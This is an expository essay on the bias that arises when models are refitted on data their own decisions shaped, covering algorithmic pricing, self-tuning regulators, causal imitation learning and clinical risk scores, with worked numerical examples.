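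For logit demand with equally price-sensitive customers and no bias, the condition for prices to settle holds if every seller's market share stays below 60%. Where the condition fails, prices may cycle, but each seller still moves its price in the direction that would raise its revenue if rivals responded as its biased estimate implies. Even when prices settle, they may do so slowly, since Light and Wang's bound on the typical price error shrinks only like T to the power −1/4.

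### Seeing rivals' prices, or randomising independently

In Light and Wang's *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), prices return to the competitive level if every seller includes all its rivals' prices in the regression. The paper calls such sellers "informed" and those who use a single-seller model "oblivious". An informed seller in the example would estimate the effect of its own price as −2 and that of its rival's price as +1, whatever the correlation between the two prices, unless it is perfect.

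When sellers see only some of their rivals' prices, they can end up pricing below the competitive level. Light and Wang give an example with three small sellers and a large one. The small sellers' price experiments have a correlation of 0.1 with each other and about 0.45 with the large seller's. Each small seller sees the large seller's price but not the other small sellers' prices. When the large seller's price is held fixed, a small seller's price tends to be slightly lower when another small seller's is higher, which corresponds to an expected response of −1/8 from the rival. The small sellers therefore overestimate their customers' price sensitivity.

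The other way to restore competitive prices is for sellers to randomise their prices independently and use only the variation this creates. With two sellers, only one needs to do this, because the correlation between their experiments is then zero in both regressions. The random price shocks from the last section would also work on pooled data if the seller used them as an instrument. Cost changes that affect both sellers would not be a valid instrument, because they also change the rival's price.

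But a seller has little reason to correct the bias. Suppose ρ = 0.5 and only the first seller starts including its rival's price. Prices fall from 4 to about 3.46 for the first seller and 3.85 for the second. The first seller's revenue falls from 24 to 23.96, and the second's falls to 22.2. In one of Light and Wang's own examples, a seller loses about 6% of its revenue by observing its rival, and in another it gains 0.3%.

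Knowing rivals' prices doesn't guarantee competitive prices either. The sellers in both models maximise revenue for the current period without considering how rivals will respond. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that if one firm can change its prices faster than its competitors, all firms may be able to charge more. When rivals follow a seller's price, the correct price sensitivity for its decision includes their response, and an estimate that holds rivals' prices fixed leaves that response out.

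### Evidence from real markets

Field studies have found higher prices where sellers use pricing software, but they don't identify omitted rival prices as the cause. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins at German petrol stations with one local competitor rose after both stations adopted such software, but not when only one did. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) adds that the increase happened gradually over a couple of years.

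Two stations that refit single-seller models could produce this pattern, and so could software that learns to collude. In simulations, Q-learning programs have colluded by cutting prices to punish a rival's price cut and then returning to the higher price. One station could help distinguish the two explanations by randomising its prices independently. If the cause is omitted rival prices, both stations' estimates of price sensitivity should rise and their prices should fall. If the other station has learned to punish price cuts, it might respond to the random ones with a price war. Light and Wang leave it to future work to measure which prices real sellers see and how the sellers' experiments are correlated.

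## Feedback controllers: when a biased estimate still gives the best control

Sellers who left out rivals' prices gained from the resulting bias, but their customers were worse off. In automatic control, a biased estimate can give the best possible result without harming anyone, as control engineers proved in the early 1970s.

A feedback controller measures a process, such as the moisture of paper leaving a machine, and adjusts an input to keep the measurement near a target. The measured output is the state and the input is the action. Let y(t) be the output's deviation from its target in period t, and u(t) the input. A simple model is

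y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise

where a is the share of a deviation that persists into the next period and b is the effect of the input. Engineers usually have to estimate a and b while the controller is running, because switching it off would be unsafe or would stop production. They call this closed-loop identification.

### Learning about a process while its controller runs

The controller reacts to past output, so the input it chooses depends on past noise. Least squares is still consistent if the noise is independent from one period to the next and the data vary enough to meet Lai and Wei's conditions.

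*Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) shows that a controller can easily prevent that variation. Suppose a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and the controller always sets u(t) = −0.2y(t). The output then follows y(t+1) = 0.8y(t) + noise, and every pair of values with a − 0.2b = 0.8 fits the data equally well. Even knowing the controller's rule, the engineer can't tell the true pair from a = 1 and b = 1, or from a = 0.8 and b = 0. Methods that use only how input and output move together, without assuming that the input acts first, can do worse. Here they would give y = −5u, which is the controller's rule rearranged.

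Changing the rule solves the problem. If the engineer uses u(t) = −0.6y(t) part of the time, the persistence falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Changing the rule's coefficient by 0.4 lowers the persistence by 0.2, so b = 0.5 and a = 0.9. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that two suitably different linear rules are enough whenever the process has as many inputs as outputs. Adding a random test signal to the input also works, whatever the feedback.

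Data collected while a controller is running can be at least as informative as data collected without one. A factory usually limits how much the output may vary, and feedback leaves more room for a test signal within that limit. In the example, the noise has variance 1 and the output's variance may not exceed 6. Without a controller, the output's variance is 5.26 before any test signal is added, so a white-noise test signal can have a variance of only 0.56. With the rule u(t) = −1.8y(t), which cancels the persistence, the test signal can have a variance of 20.

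### Noise with memory

Many disturbances last longer than one period. A simple model of such noise is w(t+1) + c·w(t), where w is independent over time and c is the share of each shock that carries over to the next period. The output y(t) contains w(t), so y(t) and any input that responds to it are correlated with the noise in the next period's equation.

Suppose c = 0.5, w has variance 1, and the controller adds an independent test signal of variance 1 to its input. Least squares then estimates b correctly, but its estimate of a is too high by

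c × Var(w) / Var(y)

With the rule u(t) = −0.2y(t) plus the test signal, the estimate of a approaches 0.98 instead of 0.9. With −1.8y(t), it approaches 1.23. Better control makes the bias larger because it removes other variation from the output, so the latest shock makes up more of what remains.

One remedy is to model the noise. For any trial values of a, b and c, the engineer can work out the past shocks from the records, one period at a time, and use them to predict the next output. The best values are those that predict most accurately. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that, under a constant target, a sufficiently varied test signal makes the data informative enough for this method. But the engineer also needs the right form of noise model. Without it, methods that relate output directly to input can stay biased, according to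 *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026).

Using the test signal as an instrument avoids the need to model the noise. In the example with the rule −0.2y(t), raising the test signal by 1 for a single period raises the next output by 0.5 on average, so b = 0.5. The controller responds to this higher output by lowering u by 0.1, and one period later the output is still 0.4 higher on average. Therefore 0.4 = 0.5a − 0.1b, which gives a = 0.9.

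*Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (Al-Tawaha, Jin and Aljanaideh, 2026) proves how accurate a related method is with limited data. The method's error shrinks like 1/√N with N observations, apart from logarithmic factors and the error from using a finite window of inputs. The engineer doesn't need to know the controller's rule, and the process may be unstable without control. But a controller that keeps the process stable can make the test signal a weak instrument, and the method then needs more data.

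### The self-tuning regulator

The self-tuning regulator uses ordinary least squares without any of these corrections. In each period it refits its model to all the data so far and then chooses the input that would bring the next output to its target if the estimates were correct. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 2020) reports that two groups independently found this worked even when the noise was correlated over time, in simulations published in 1970.

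In *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, Åström and Wittenmark (1973) used two theorems to explain why a biased estimate can still give the best control. Both assume that the estimates converge. Under the first theorem, the output is then uncorrelated with its own past values and with past inputs at particular delays. Under the second, which covers general linear processes, the regulator ends up with the minimum variance rule, the one an engineer would calculate from the true coefficients to make the output vary as little as possible. Åström and Wittenmark called this "somewhat surprising since the least squares estimate is biased".

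Industrial trials followed quickly. In 1973 a computer in Lund, Sweden, controlled an ore crusher in Kiruna, 1,400 km away, over a telephone line. Åström's lecture reports a 15% rise in production, and fuel savings of 3% from a self-tuning autopilot on ships. These trials compared the regulator with conventional control, so they show it was useful but don't isolate the effect of the bias.

### One coefficient, worked through

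Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, analyses a process with a single unknown coefficient. The numbers below are an addition to his analysis. The process is

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + u(t) + w(t+1) + c·w(t)

The engineer knows that the input has an effect of 1 and estimates only a, by regressing y(t+1) − u(t) on y(t). If the current estimate is θ, the controller sets u(t) = −θy(t). Writing φ for a − θ, the output follows

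y(t+1) = φy(t) + w(t+1) + c·w(t)

If φ is between −1 and 1, the output is stable and its variance is

Var(y) = Var(w) × (1 + c² + 2cφ) / (1 − φ²)

The next estimate is a + c × Var(w)/Var(y), as in the last example. At a fixed point this equals θ, so

−φ = c(1 − φ²) / (1 + c² + 2cφ)

which rearranges to

(φ + c)(1 + cφ) = 0

The solutions are φ = −c and φ = −1/c. If |c| < 1, the second makes deviations grow every period, so the only fixed point with a stable output is φ = −c, where θ = a + c. With a = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the estimate is 1.4.

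With this estimate, the output equals w. If y(t) = w(t), then −0.5y(t) and 0.5w(t) cancel, which leaves y(t+1) = w(t+1). No controller can do better, because nothing observed by period t predicts w(t+1). With the true value, 0.9, the same controller would produce an output of w(t+1) + 0.5w(t), whose variance is 1.25 times as large.

The table starts with no control and refits to a large new batch of data each time. Var(w) is 1.

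| Estimate in use | Output variance | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.32 | 0.944 |
| 0.944 | 1.21 | 1.314 |
| 1.314 | 1.01 | 1.396 |
| 1.396 | 1.00 | 1.400 |

The first estimate is within 5% of the true coefficient. Each later estimate is further from it but gives better control. The estimates also settle unusually fast. The bias depends on the output's variance, which hardly changes with θ near its minimum, so the slope of the refitting map at 1.4 is zero.

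The regulator can still work when the engineer assumes the wrong value for the effect of the input. If the true effect is 0.5 but the engineer assumes 1, the estimate of a settles at 2.8. The controller then sets u(t) = −2.8y(t), which changes the next output by −1.4y(t), exactly as before. The slope of the refitting map is now 1 minus the ratio of the true effect to the assumed one. The swings grow if the assumed effect is less than half the true one, and the estimate moves away from the fixed point if the assumed effect has the wrong sign. Åström gives the same limit of one half in his lecture.

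### Why the bias helps

The controller needs a forecast of the next output to choose the input. Under the best rule, the latest deviation equals the latest shock, and half of that shock carries over into the next period. A deviation of 10 therefore leads to an expected deviation of 14 before the input acts, with 9 coming through the process itself and 5 through the noise. Least squares estimates a coefficient of 1.4, which forecasts best in the data because its bias of 0.5 captures the predictable part of the noise.

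The first theorem has a similar explanation. The controller chooses the input that makes the forecast zero, so the forecast error equals the output. Least squares makes forecast errors uncorrelated with the regressor, y(t). Once the estimates settle, today's output therefore no longer helps to predict tomorrow's, which leaves no predictable part for the controller to cancel.

It also matters that the noise affects the real process. When a lasting disturbance makes the paper too wet, the controller should respond to it. On the delivery platform, gaming raised the recorded reward without improving service, so predicting that reward more accurately led to worse bonuses. A controller can have the same problem if its sensor drifts, because it would keep the reading on target while the true moisture drifted the other way.

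Independent sensor errors are less harmful. Suppose the true deviation has a persistence of 0.9, and both the shocks to it and the errors in measuring it have variance 1. Least squares is then biased, as it was for the exercise app, and *Error-In-Variables Methods for Efficient System Identification with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2025) derives the bias for controlled processes. In terms of the measured output, the noise has a c of about −0.36, and the self-tuning regulator settles at an estimate of 0.54. Its weak response is appropriate because part of each measured deviation is measurement error. The true deviation has a variance of 1.48 under this regulator, compared with 1.81 under a controller that uses the correct coefficient, 0.9.

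### When the result fails

The estimate of 1.4 is useful only for this controller. Without control, deviations shrink by 10% per period, but an engineer who took 1.4 for the true persistence would conclude that they grow by 40% and might never risk switching the controller off.

The model must also include enough past values. Suppose the shock returns after two periods instead of one, so that the noise is w(t+1) + 0.5w(t−1). The estimate in the one-coefficient regulator then settles at the true value, 0.9, so it is unbiased, but the output's variance is 1.25, above the minimum of 1. Adding y(t−1) to both the regression and the controller lets the regulator reach that minimum, with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.5.

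A moving target causes a related problem. Suppose the target varies independently from period to period with a variance of 3, and the controller knows the next target in advance. The latest shock is then the difference between the output and its target, so the output alone measures the shock less accurately. The one-coefficient regulator in the original example settles at 1.02, and its tracking error has a variance of 1.19. If the regression also includes the previous target, coefficients of 1.4 and −0.5 are a fixed point and reduce that variance to 1. Åström's 1975 paper also adds reference values to the estimated model when the target changes.

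If large inputs are undesirable, the engineer should no longer minimise the output's variance alone. Suppose the goal is instead to minimise the sum of the variances of the output and the input, and the engineer puts the current estimate into the standard formula for that problem. The estimate settles at about 1.29 and the sum is 2.26. The controller calculated from the true coefficient gives 2.39, and the best controller that responds only to the latest output gives 2.24, so the bias still helps here but the result is no longer optimal.

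Some processes rule out minimum variance control. For example, if an input has an immediate effect of 1 and an effect of 2 one period later, the controller has to cancel the delayed effect of each input with a new input twice as large. The output stays close to its target while the inputs grow without limit. The convergence results that Åström lists in his lecture exclude such processes and require the engineer to know the delay before the input acts, the sign of its first effect and an upper limit on the number of past values that matter.

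Even then, the estimates may not converge if the noise depends strongly on past shocks. The control theorist Lennart Ljung found examples of this failure and a condition that guarantees convergence. If the noise is w(t+1) + c₁w(t) + c₂w(t−1) + ⋯, his condition holds whenever the absolute values of the c's add up to less than 1. With a single c, this is the condition in the worked example.

### Good control with poor estimates

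A regulator that estimates both a and b can control well even when both estimates are wrong. It cancels the expected deviation by setting u(t) = −(a/b)y(t), which depends only on the ratio of a to b. Estimates of 1.8 and 1 therefore give the same inputs as the true values of 0.9 and 0.5.

*Control and Identification in Least-Squares Self-Tuning Regulation with Unknown Input Gain* (Liu, 2026) compares how fast the estimates of the ratio and of the coefficients converge when the noise has no memory. If the target is always zero, the squared error of the ratio shrinks like (log log n)/n after n periods, but the squared error of the coefficients shrinks only like (log log log n)/log n. Between a thousand and a million periods, the first expression falls by a factor of about 700, while the second falls by only about a quarter. If the target is a nonzero constant, the coefficients converge as fast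 as the ratio, because the controller must then also estimate the input that holds the output at that level.

Liu's regulator needs no test signal, as long as its estimate of b is never exactly zero and the process meets conditions similar to those above. Self-tuning regulators don't always converge in other settings. *Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (2021) reviews versions that add random noise to the input, sometimes with a variance that falls over time, like the shrinking price shocks in retail.

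### Remembering more of the past

Adding y(t−1) to the regression helped because older outputs contain information about the noise. Leon and Kara (2026) extend this idea in *Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Beyond i.i.d. Noise* to processes that may be nonlinear and whose noise may depend on its entire past. Their controller treats the current state and the last N states and actions together as the state. They prove that Q-learning on this longer state converges to the best policy for the approximate model if the possible histories appear regularly enough in the data. They also bound how much worse that policy is than one that uses the whole history.

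The bound depends on how well a short history predicts the noise. The prediction error shrinks roughly like √N·ρ^√N, where ρ < 1 describes how quickly the influence of past noise fades. Squaring the factor ρ^√N requires quadrupling N, and the number of histories grows much faster than that. With ten possible states and ten actions, remembering five past periods gives 100 billion histories.

Leon and Kara also require the noise to depend only weakly on its past. All past values together must change the distribution of the next one by less than a quarter of the largest possible change. The worked example violates this condition if its shocks are normally distributed, because an extreme past value can shift the next one arbitrarily far. The self-tuning regulator handles that example with a single coefficient because it only has to predict the next output, not the whole distribution of the noise.

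## Copying a pilot whose errors persist from one moment to the next

The self-tuning regulator cancelled the predictable part of the noise, but a program that copies an expert repeats it.

Imitation learning means learning a policy from an expert's recorded decisions. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, regresses the expert's actions on the states and uses the fitted equation as the policy. The true coefficient in this regression is the expert's own rule.

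Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, study disturbances that affect several actions in a row. In one example, a quadcopter pilot tries to fly straight in a persistent wind. The recorded heading is the intended heading plus the wind's effect. That effect moves the aircraft, so it is part of the next state. Because the wind persists, it also affects the next recorded action, so the state, which is the regressor, is correlated with the noise in the action. Unsteady hands can cause the same problem. *Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (2026) cites findings that people's errors in carrying out movements are correlated over time.

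### A pilot who moves only left and right

The following example is an addition to Swamy and colleagues' paper. Let s(t) be the aircraft's distance to the right of its course, and let a(t) be its sideways move:

s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t)

a(t) = k·s(t) + u(t) + u(t−1)

The pilot's correction k is between −2 and 0. The u's are independent gusts with variance 1, and each gust affects two successive actions.

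The position s(t) contains u(t−1), which was part of the previous action, but not u(t). Its covariance with the noise is therefore 1. Combining the two equations gives s(t+1) = (1+k)s(t) + u(t) + u(t−1), and in the long run both sides have the same variance V:

V = (1+k)²V + 2 + 2(1+k)

The solution is V = 2/|k|. By the OLS limit formula, the regression of actions on positions approaches

k + 1/V = k + |k|/2 = k/2

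so the copy corrects half as strongly as the pilot.

Suppose k = −0.5 and the aircraft is 4 metres to the right. The pilot steers 2 metres back to the left. An aircraft that far to the right has usually just been hit by a gust from the left, which is still blowing and pushes it 1 metre to the right on average. The recorded move is then only 1 metre to the left on average, so the copy learns to steer 1 metre. When the copy flies, the wind pushes against that weaker correction too.

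### Copies of copies

Now suppose the copy replaces the pilot, and someone trains a second copy on the first one's flights in the same kind of wind.

| Who flies | Correction | Variance of position | Estimate from these flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | −0.5 | 4 | −0.25 |
| First copy | −0.25 | 8 | −0.125 |
| Second copy | −0.125 | 16 | −0.0625 |

Each copy halves the correction and doubles the variance, so the refitting map has a slope of 0.5 and a fixed point of zero. At zero, the copy doesn't correct at all and the aircraft drifts without limit. The true coefficient changes from round to round, unlike on the delivery platform, because each regression estimates the rule of whoever flew last, and the new flights contain no information about the original pilot.

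Pooling all the flights slows the decline but doesn't stop it. If each generation contributes the same number of observations, the corrections are k, k/2, k/3, k/4 and so on, and the variances are 4, 8, 12 and 16.

Robotics researchers have retrained policies on the policies' own attempts, with mixed results. In *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), a policy retrained on its own successful episodes scored 0.13 to 0.30 lower than before, depending on the learning rate, while retraining on the original demonstrations raised the score by 0.31. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) found no reliable gain from adding a chess-playing robot's own attempts to its demonstrations. But in *FreeAct* (2026), one round of retraining on the best-scored attempts raised average success from 57% to 74%, although success on one task fell from 82% to 56%. All three studies used grades of the attempts,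 which can offset a decline. None of them attributes its result to correlated noise.

### The previous position as an instrument

The previous position, s(t−1), can serve as an instrument because it affects s(t) but contains neither of the gusts in a(t), which both came later. When the aircraft is 4 metres to the right, its next position averages 3 metres to the right, and the action recorded at that next position averages 1.5 metres to the left. Dividing the average action by the average next position gives −1.5/3 = −0.5, the pilot's true correction. If every generation used this method, each copy would match its predecessor apart from sampling error.

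Swamy (2022) points out in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* that economists often argue at length that an instrument is valid, whereas here "the arrow of time gives us an instrument for free".

Most policies are nonlinear, so ordinary two-stage least squares isn't enough. A nonlinear policy's average action over several positions differs from its action at the average position. Swamy and colleagues propose two algorithms that account for this difference.

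DoubIL, which needs a simulator, first clones the expert in the ordinary way. This clone is a poor policy, but it correctly forecasts the recorded actions, including the wind's effect on them. Starting from each recorded state, DoubIL uses the clone and the simulator to generate possible next states. The simulated gusts are new, so they are unrelated to the gusts in the recorded next action. DoubIL then fits a second policy whose average action over the simulated states matches that recorded action.

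Averaging over simulated states is essential. Swamy and colleagues' short listing of the algorithm pairs each recorded action with a single simulated state and runs an ordinary regression. In the pilot example, that would give −0.28, hardly better than −0.25, because the new gusts act like measurement error in the regressor. The version in their experiments removes this error by averaging over four or eight simulated states and using two independent sets of them in each update.

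ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains the policy against a second model, which uses the previous state to predict the gap between the recorded action and the policy's action. Training changes the policy until the previous state no longer predicts a gap. If the policy is the ordinary copy, with a correction of −0.25, a previous position 4 metres to the right predicts a recorded action 0.75 metres further left than the copy's. With a correction of −0.5, the predicted gap is zero.

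### Guarantees and tests

Swamy and colleagues prove that the learner's total reward over T steps falls short of the expert's by at most

cκεT²

when the reward in each step is between −1 and 1. Here ε is the typical size of the gap that the previous state still predicts. The constant c depends on the noise and is 1/2 for a standard normal distribution. The factor κ measures how weak the instrument is, as the largest possible ratio of the policy's true error to the error that the previous state reveals. In the pilot example, κ is 4/3 when k = −0.5 but 4 when k = −1.5, because a pilot who corrects strongly leaves little connection between one position and the next.

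The bound is loose for long tasks. Over 1,000 steps, total rewards can't differ by more than 2,000, so with c = 1/2 and κ = 1 the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.004. The bound also assumes the learner meets the same kind of wind as the expert.

Another result gives a test for correlated noise. In any state, the difference between the cloned policy and the instrument-based policy equals the average disturbance in that state. At 4 metres to the right, the cloned policy moves 1 metre left and the instrument-based policy moves 2 metres left, so the average gust is 1 metre. The test works only if the instrument is valid.

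Swamy and colleagues trained expert programs on three simulated tasks and added normally distributed noise to their actions, with each shock affecting two successive actions. The standard deviation of the noise was 0.5 for landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), 3 for a running robot (HalfCheetah) and 2 for a four-legged one (Ant). Across four runs of each task, both algorithms matched the expert's intended actions better than cloning did. Their advantage in LunarLander was largest with few demonstrations. With enough data, both algorithms nearly matched the expert's reward in the other two tasks. The noise in these tests lasted exactly as long as the algorithms assumed, so the results don't show how well the methods work in real wind.

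### How far back to look

A past state is a valid instrument only if every disturbance in it has died out by the current action. If each gust affects three actions instead of two, the position one step back contains a gust that is still blowing. The table continues the example with k = −0.5 and gives the long-run estimates.

| Instrument | Estimated correction | Correlation with current position |
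|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary regression) | −0.16 | – |
| Position one step back | −0.34 | 0.84 |
| Position two steps back | −0.50 | 0.56 |
| Position three steps back | −0.50 | 0.28 |

Going back further than necessary is safe but requires more data. Going back a third step halves the correlation, so the same precision takes about four times as much data. Swamy and colleagues found that the correlation weakened similarly in a simulated control problem as they made the noise last longer.

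Wind that fades gradually causes a worse problem. Suppose that, apart from fresh variation, 90% of the wind's strength carries over to the next step. Ordinary regression then gives −0.03, and using the position one, two or three steps back as an instrument gives −0.07, −0.08 or −0.09. These estimates approach −0.1, so an analyst who used earlier and earlier positions until the estimate stopped changing would accept a correction one fifth as strong as the pilot's. Going further back removes the bias only if the wind fades faster than the aircraft's own deviations, which the pilot halves at each step. If 30% of the wind carried over, the same three instruments would give −0.42, −0.46 and −0.48, approaching the pilot's actual correction of −0.5.

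Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, found that DoubIL and ResiduIL did much worse when each disturbance affected three actions. Their method finds how far back a valid instrument lies by trying past states one at a time, starting with the most recent. It fits a policy with each state as the instrument and accepts the first state that is statistically independent of the remaining error.

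They also prove that this test fails when the whole system is linear and normally distributed. Fitting with an instrument makes the error uncorrelated with that instrument, and for normal variables this implies independence. The wrong estimate of −0.34 in the table would therefore pass. The test can work when the distributions are not normal or the policy is nonlinear, and in Zeng and colleagues' simulations it eventually gave the correct choice more than 80% of the time. Their policies also outperformed cloning when there was no lasting disturbance. Cloning has no bias to correct in that case, so some of the policies' advantage must come from something else.

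In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) leave the choice of lag to the user, who generally can't confirm it from the data. They also tested lags that were too short. In the next table, the disturbance lasts 10 steps. A reward of 1 matches an expert without noise, and 0 matches random actions.

| Lag used | Half Cheetah | Airline ticket pricing |
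|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

In the Half Cheetah task, a lag of six worked almost as well as the correct lag, even though disturbances six steps apart still had a correlation of 0.4. A lag of five halved the reward. In the ticket-pricing task, results got steadily worse as the lag shortened. A slightly invalid instrument can therefore work well enough in one task and harm performance in another.

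### Information that only the expert has

A copy should ignore the wind's unintended effects on the pilot's actions, but it should try to recover any information that the pilot acted on and the records omit. In Shao and colleagues' ticket example, the airline's experts know about seasonal demand and special events, while fluctuating operating costs add noise to the prices. The researchers' algorithm, DML-IL, uses the history from before the lag both as an instrument against the noise and to help infer demand. It earned more than ResiduIL, which removes the noise but can't infer demand. When the noise lasted 20 steps, though, the usable history was so old that most of this advantage disappeared.

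*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies hidden information that stays the same for a whole episode. Past states can't serve as instruments because the hidden context affects all of them, but they do contain clues about it. In Swamy's example, a self-driving car whose sensors miss a stop sign could still infer that it should slow down by observing the cars around it.

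Cloning the expert with a model that sees the whole history of states and actions can fail, because that history contains the expert's actions during training but the learner's own actions afterwards. A learner that treats its own actions as the expert's may keep repeating them, which researchers call latching.

Swamy and colleagues demonstrate this with five arms, one of which is correct. The expert knows which and usually picks it, while the learner sees only unreliable feedback. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and the feedback 70% of the time. If the learner mistakes its own choice for the expert's, each pull multiplies the odds that this arm is correct, relative to any one other arm, by 0.9/0.025 = 36. Negative feedback reduces those odds only to 3/7 of their value, so the learner becomes more confident in a wrong arm with every pull. In one of their simulations, such a learner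 was still right only a fifth of the time after 2,000 steps.

Their remedy is to train the learner on its own rollouts, meaning episodes in which it chooses the actions. In one version, called DAgger, the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner's average reward then approaches the expert's, provided that the history eventually reveals the context and the learner can recover from early mistakes. In simulated running tasks where only the expert knew the target speed, giving the learner access to the last five steps made cloning worse but did not sharply reduce performance with DAgger. An expert who can provide such labels would also solve the wind problem, because each label is the intended action, without the gust.

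*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) deals with hidden conditions when no expert is available to ask. It simulates a four-legged robot in a maze with a hidden wind. The expert sees which way the robot faces, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The remedy is to leave the compass out of the regression. The analyst has to know what causes what, because a causal diagram determines which variables to omit. In the medium-sized maze, the expert succeeded 87.6% of the time, cloning without the compass 77.9%, and cloning with it 0%.

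Those tests changed the wind after training. When the wind kept the same pattern as in the demonstrations, learners that used the compass did about as well as those that didn't, and sometimes better, so testing under those conditions would not have exposed the problem. But the pilot's copy flies worse even in the wind it trained in.

In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) consider hidden conditions that persist, such as the grip of a road. An expert driver senses the grip, but the records contain only noisy signs of it, such as wheel slip. Bo and Ghassami combine those signs with earlier states, much as the exercise app could combine two readings of stress. They try to find the action the expert would choose most often in a given state, across all levels of grip. This policy doesn't depend on how accurate the sensors are, so it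 still works after someone replaces them. However, it ignores the current reading, and Bo and Ghassami accept that ordinary cloning with the readings is often sensible when conditions stay the same. On an icy road, their policy would brake as the expert most often does at that speed, even if the wheels were already slipping.

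## Clinical risk scores refitted after doctors have acted on them

Refitting a clinical risk score on patients whose doctors used the previous version creates the same kind of problem as training the second copy of the pilot on flights that the first copy had flown.

A risk score estimates a patient's probability of a bad outcome, such as a heart attack, from features such as age and blood pressure. Developers need to refit scores because patient populations and treatments change, as *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains. But a useful score changes outcomes. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a hospital gives extra follow-up care to patients with a high predicted risk of readmission, and this care keeps them out of hospital. If the records omit the follow-up, these patients appear to have been at low risk all along.

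The treatment is then an omitted variable. It depends on the patient's features because doctors respond to the old score, so using the score creates the correlation between the features and the noise.

### A linear example

The following example is an addition to the published work. Suppose a patient's untreated risk is βx, where x is a recorded feature, and the current score predicts θx. Doctors give more treatment to patients with higher scores, which lowers the risk by κθx. The recorded outcome is

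y = βx − κθx + v

where v is ordinary noise. A regression of y on x that leaves out the treatment approaches

β − κθ

This refitting map is a straight line with slope −κ and fixed point β/(1 + κ). The table uses β = 1, κ = 0.5 and patients whose untreated risk is 30%.

| Estimate in use | Predicted risk | Risk removed by treatment (points) | Actual risk | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15 | 15% | 0.5 |
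| 0.5 | 15% | 7.5 | 22.5% | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 22.5% | 11.3 | 18.8% | 0.625 |
| 0.625 | 18.8% | 9.4 | 20.6% | 0.688 |
| 0.667 (limit) | 20% | 10 | 20% | 0.667 |

The first score was correct. After one refit, patients whom treatment had kept well appear to be at low risk, so doctors treat them less and 50% more of them have the bad outcome. With further refits, the rate settles at 20 in 100, lower than after the first refit but still above the 15 in 100 under the first score, even though the final score predicts these patients' outcomes exactly.

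With κ = 1.2, the estimates swing wider with each refit, as they did with the slope of −1.2 in the first section. Real treatments can't have this effect, because they can't remove more risk than a patient has. They can still produce cycles if doctors use a cut-off or have limited capacity. Suppose two equally large groups have untreated risks of 30% and 20%, treatment halves the risk, and a clinic can treat only one group. It first treats the 30% group, whose risk falls to 15%. The refitted score then ranks the other group higher, so the clinic switches to that group, and after the next refit it switches back. The average risk across both groups is 17.5% when the clinic treats the 30% group and 20% when it treats the other.

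Refitting can also hide the danger of a risk factor. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give the example of QRISK3, a cardiovascular risk score. If high scores lead doctors to prescribe drugs for high blood pressure, a refitted score will underestimate how dangerous untreated high blood pressure is.

### Repeated updating in general

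Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse this loop without assuming that risk is linear. They divide a patient's features into fixed ones (such as age), ones that doctors can change (such as current medication), and ones that affect risk but are missing from the score. Doctors see the score, then change some of the features. The outcome depends on the features' values after these changes, but the analyst sees only the values from before. Each round has new patients, and the analyst refits the score using only that round's data.

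For a patient with given features, the new score is a function of the old one. Liley and colleagues assume that a higher score always leads to more intervention and that more intervention lowers risk, so this function slopes downwards and has exactly one fixed point, a score that refitting leaves unchanged. They prove that the scores converge if the score affects doctors' interventions weakly enough and those interventions affect risk weakly enough. If the function's slope at the fixed point is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values.

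In one of their examples, a patient's untreated risk is 50%, and small changes in the patient's features have large effects on that risk. Their formula gives successive scores of 50%, 4%, 43% and 6%, and later scores settle into alternating between about 9% and 33%. A patient whose condition never changed would therefore look safe after one update and at high risk after the next.

Liley and colleagues leave open what happens when analysts pool data from different rounds. In the linear example, pooling damps the swings. With κ = 1.2 and equal weight on every round, including the original untreated patients, the estimates are 1, 0.4, 0.44 and 0.448, approaching the same fixed point as before, 0.455. Pooling therefore makes the score stable but leaves it less than half as high as it should be.

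Even when the scores converge, they may not make the best use of a limited budget. Liley and colleagues show this in an example with two equally common types of patient. The converged score leads to an average risk of 42.8%, but giving all the treatment to the higher-risk type would lower it to 42.3% on the same budget. The gap is small, so this example doesn't show that the loss is usually serious.

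Liley and colleagues also show that a better statistical method can appear worse. Their first score is crude and gives every patient a risk of either 73% or 20%. Their second is a logistic regression, which has the correct form for this example. If nobody acted on the scores, the crude score's average error would be about 12 percentage points and the regression's about 6. But when the regression is fitted to patients whose doctors used the crude score, its average error is about 20 points. A hospital that compared 12 with 20 would keep the crude method. They recommend fitting both methods to the same round of data before choosing between them.

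### Why accuracy is a poor guide

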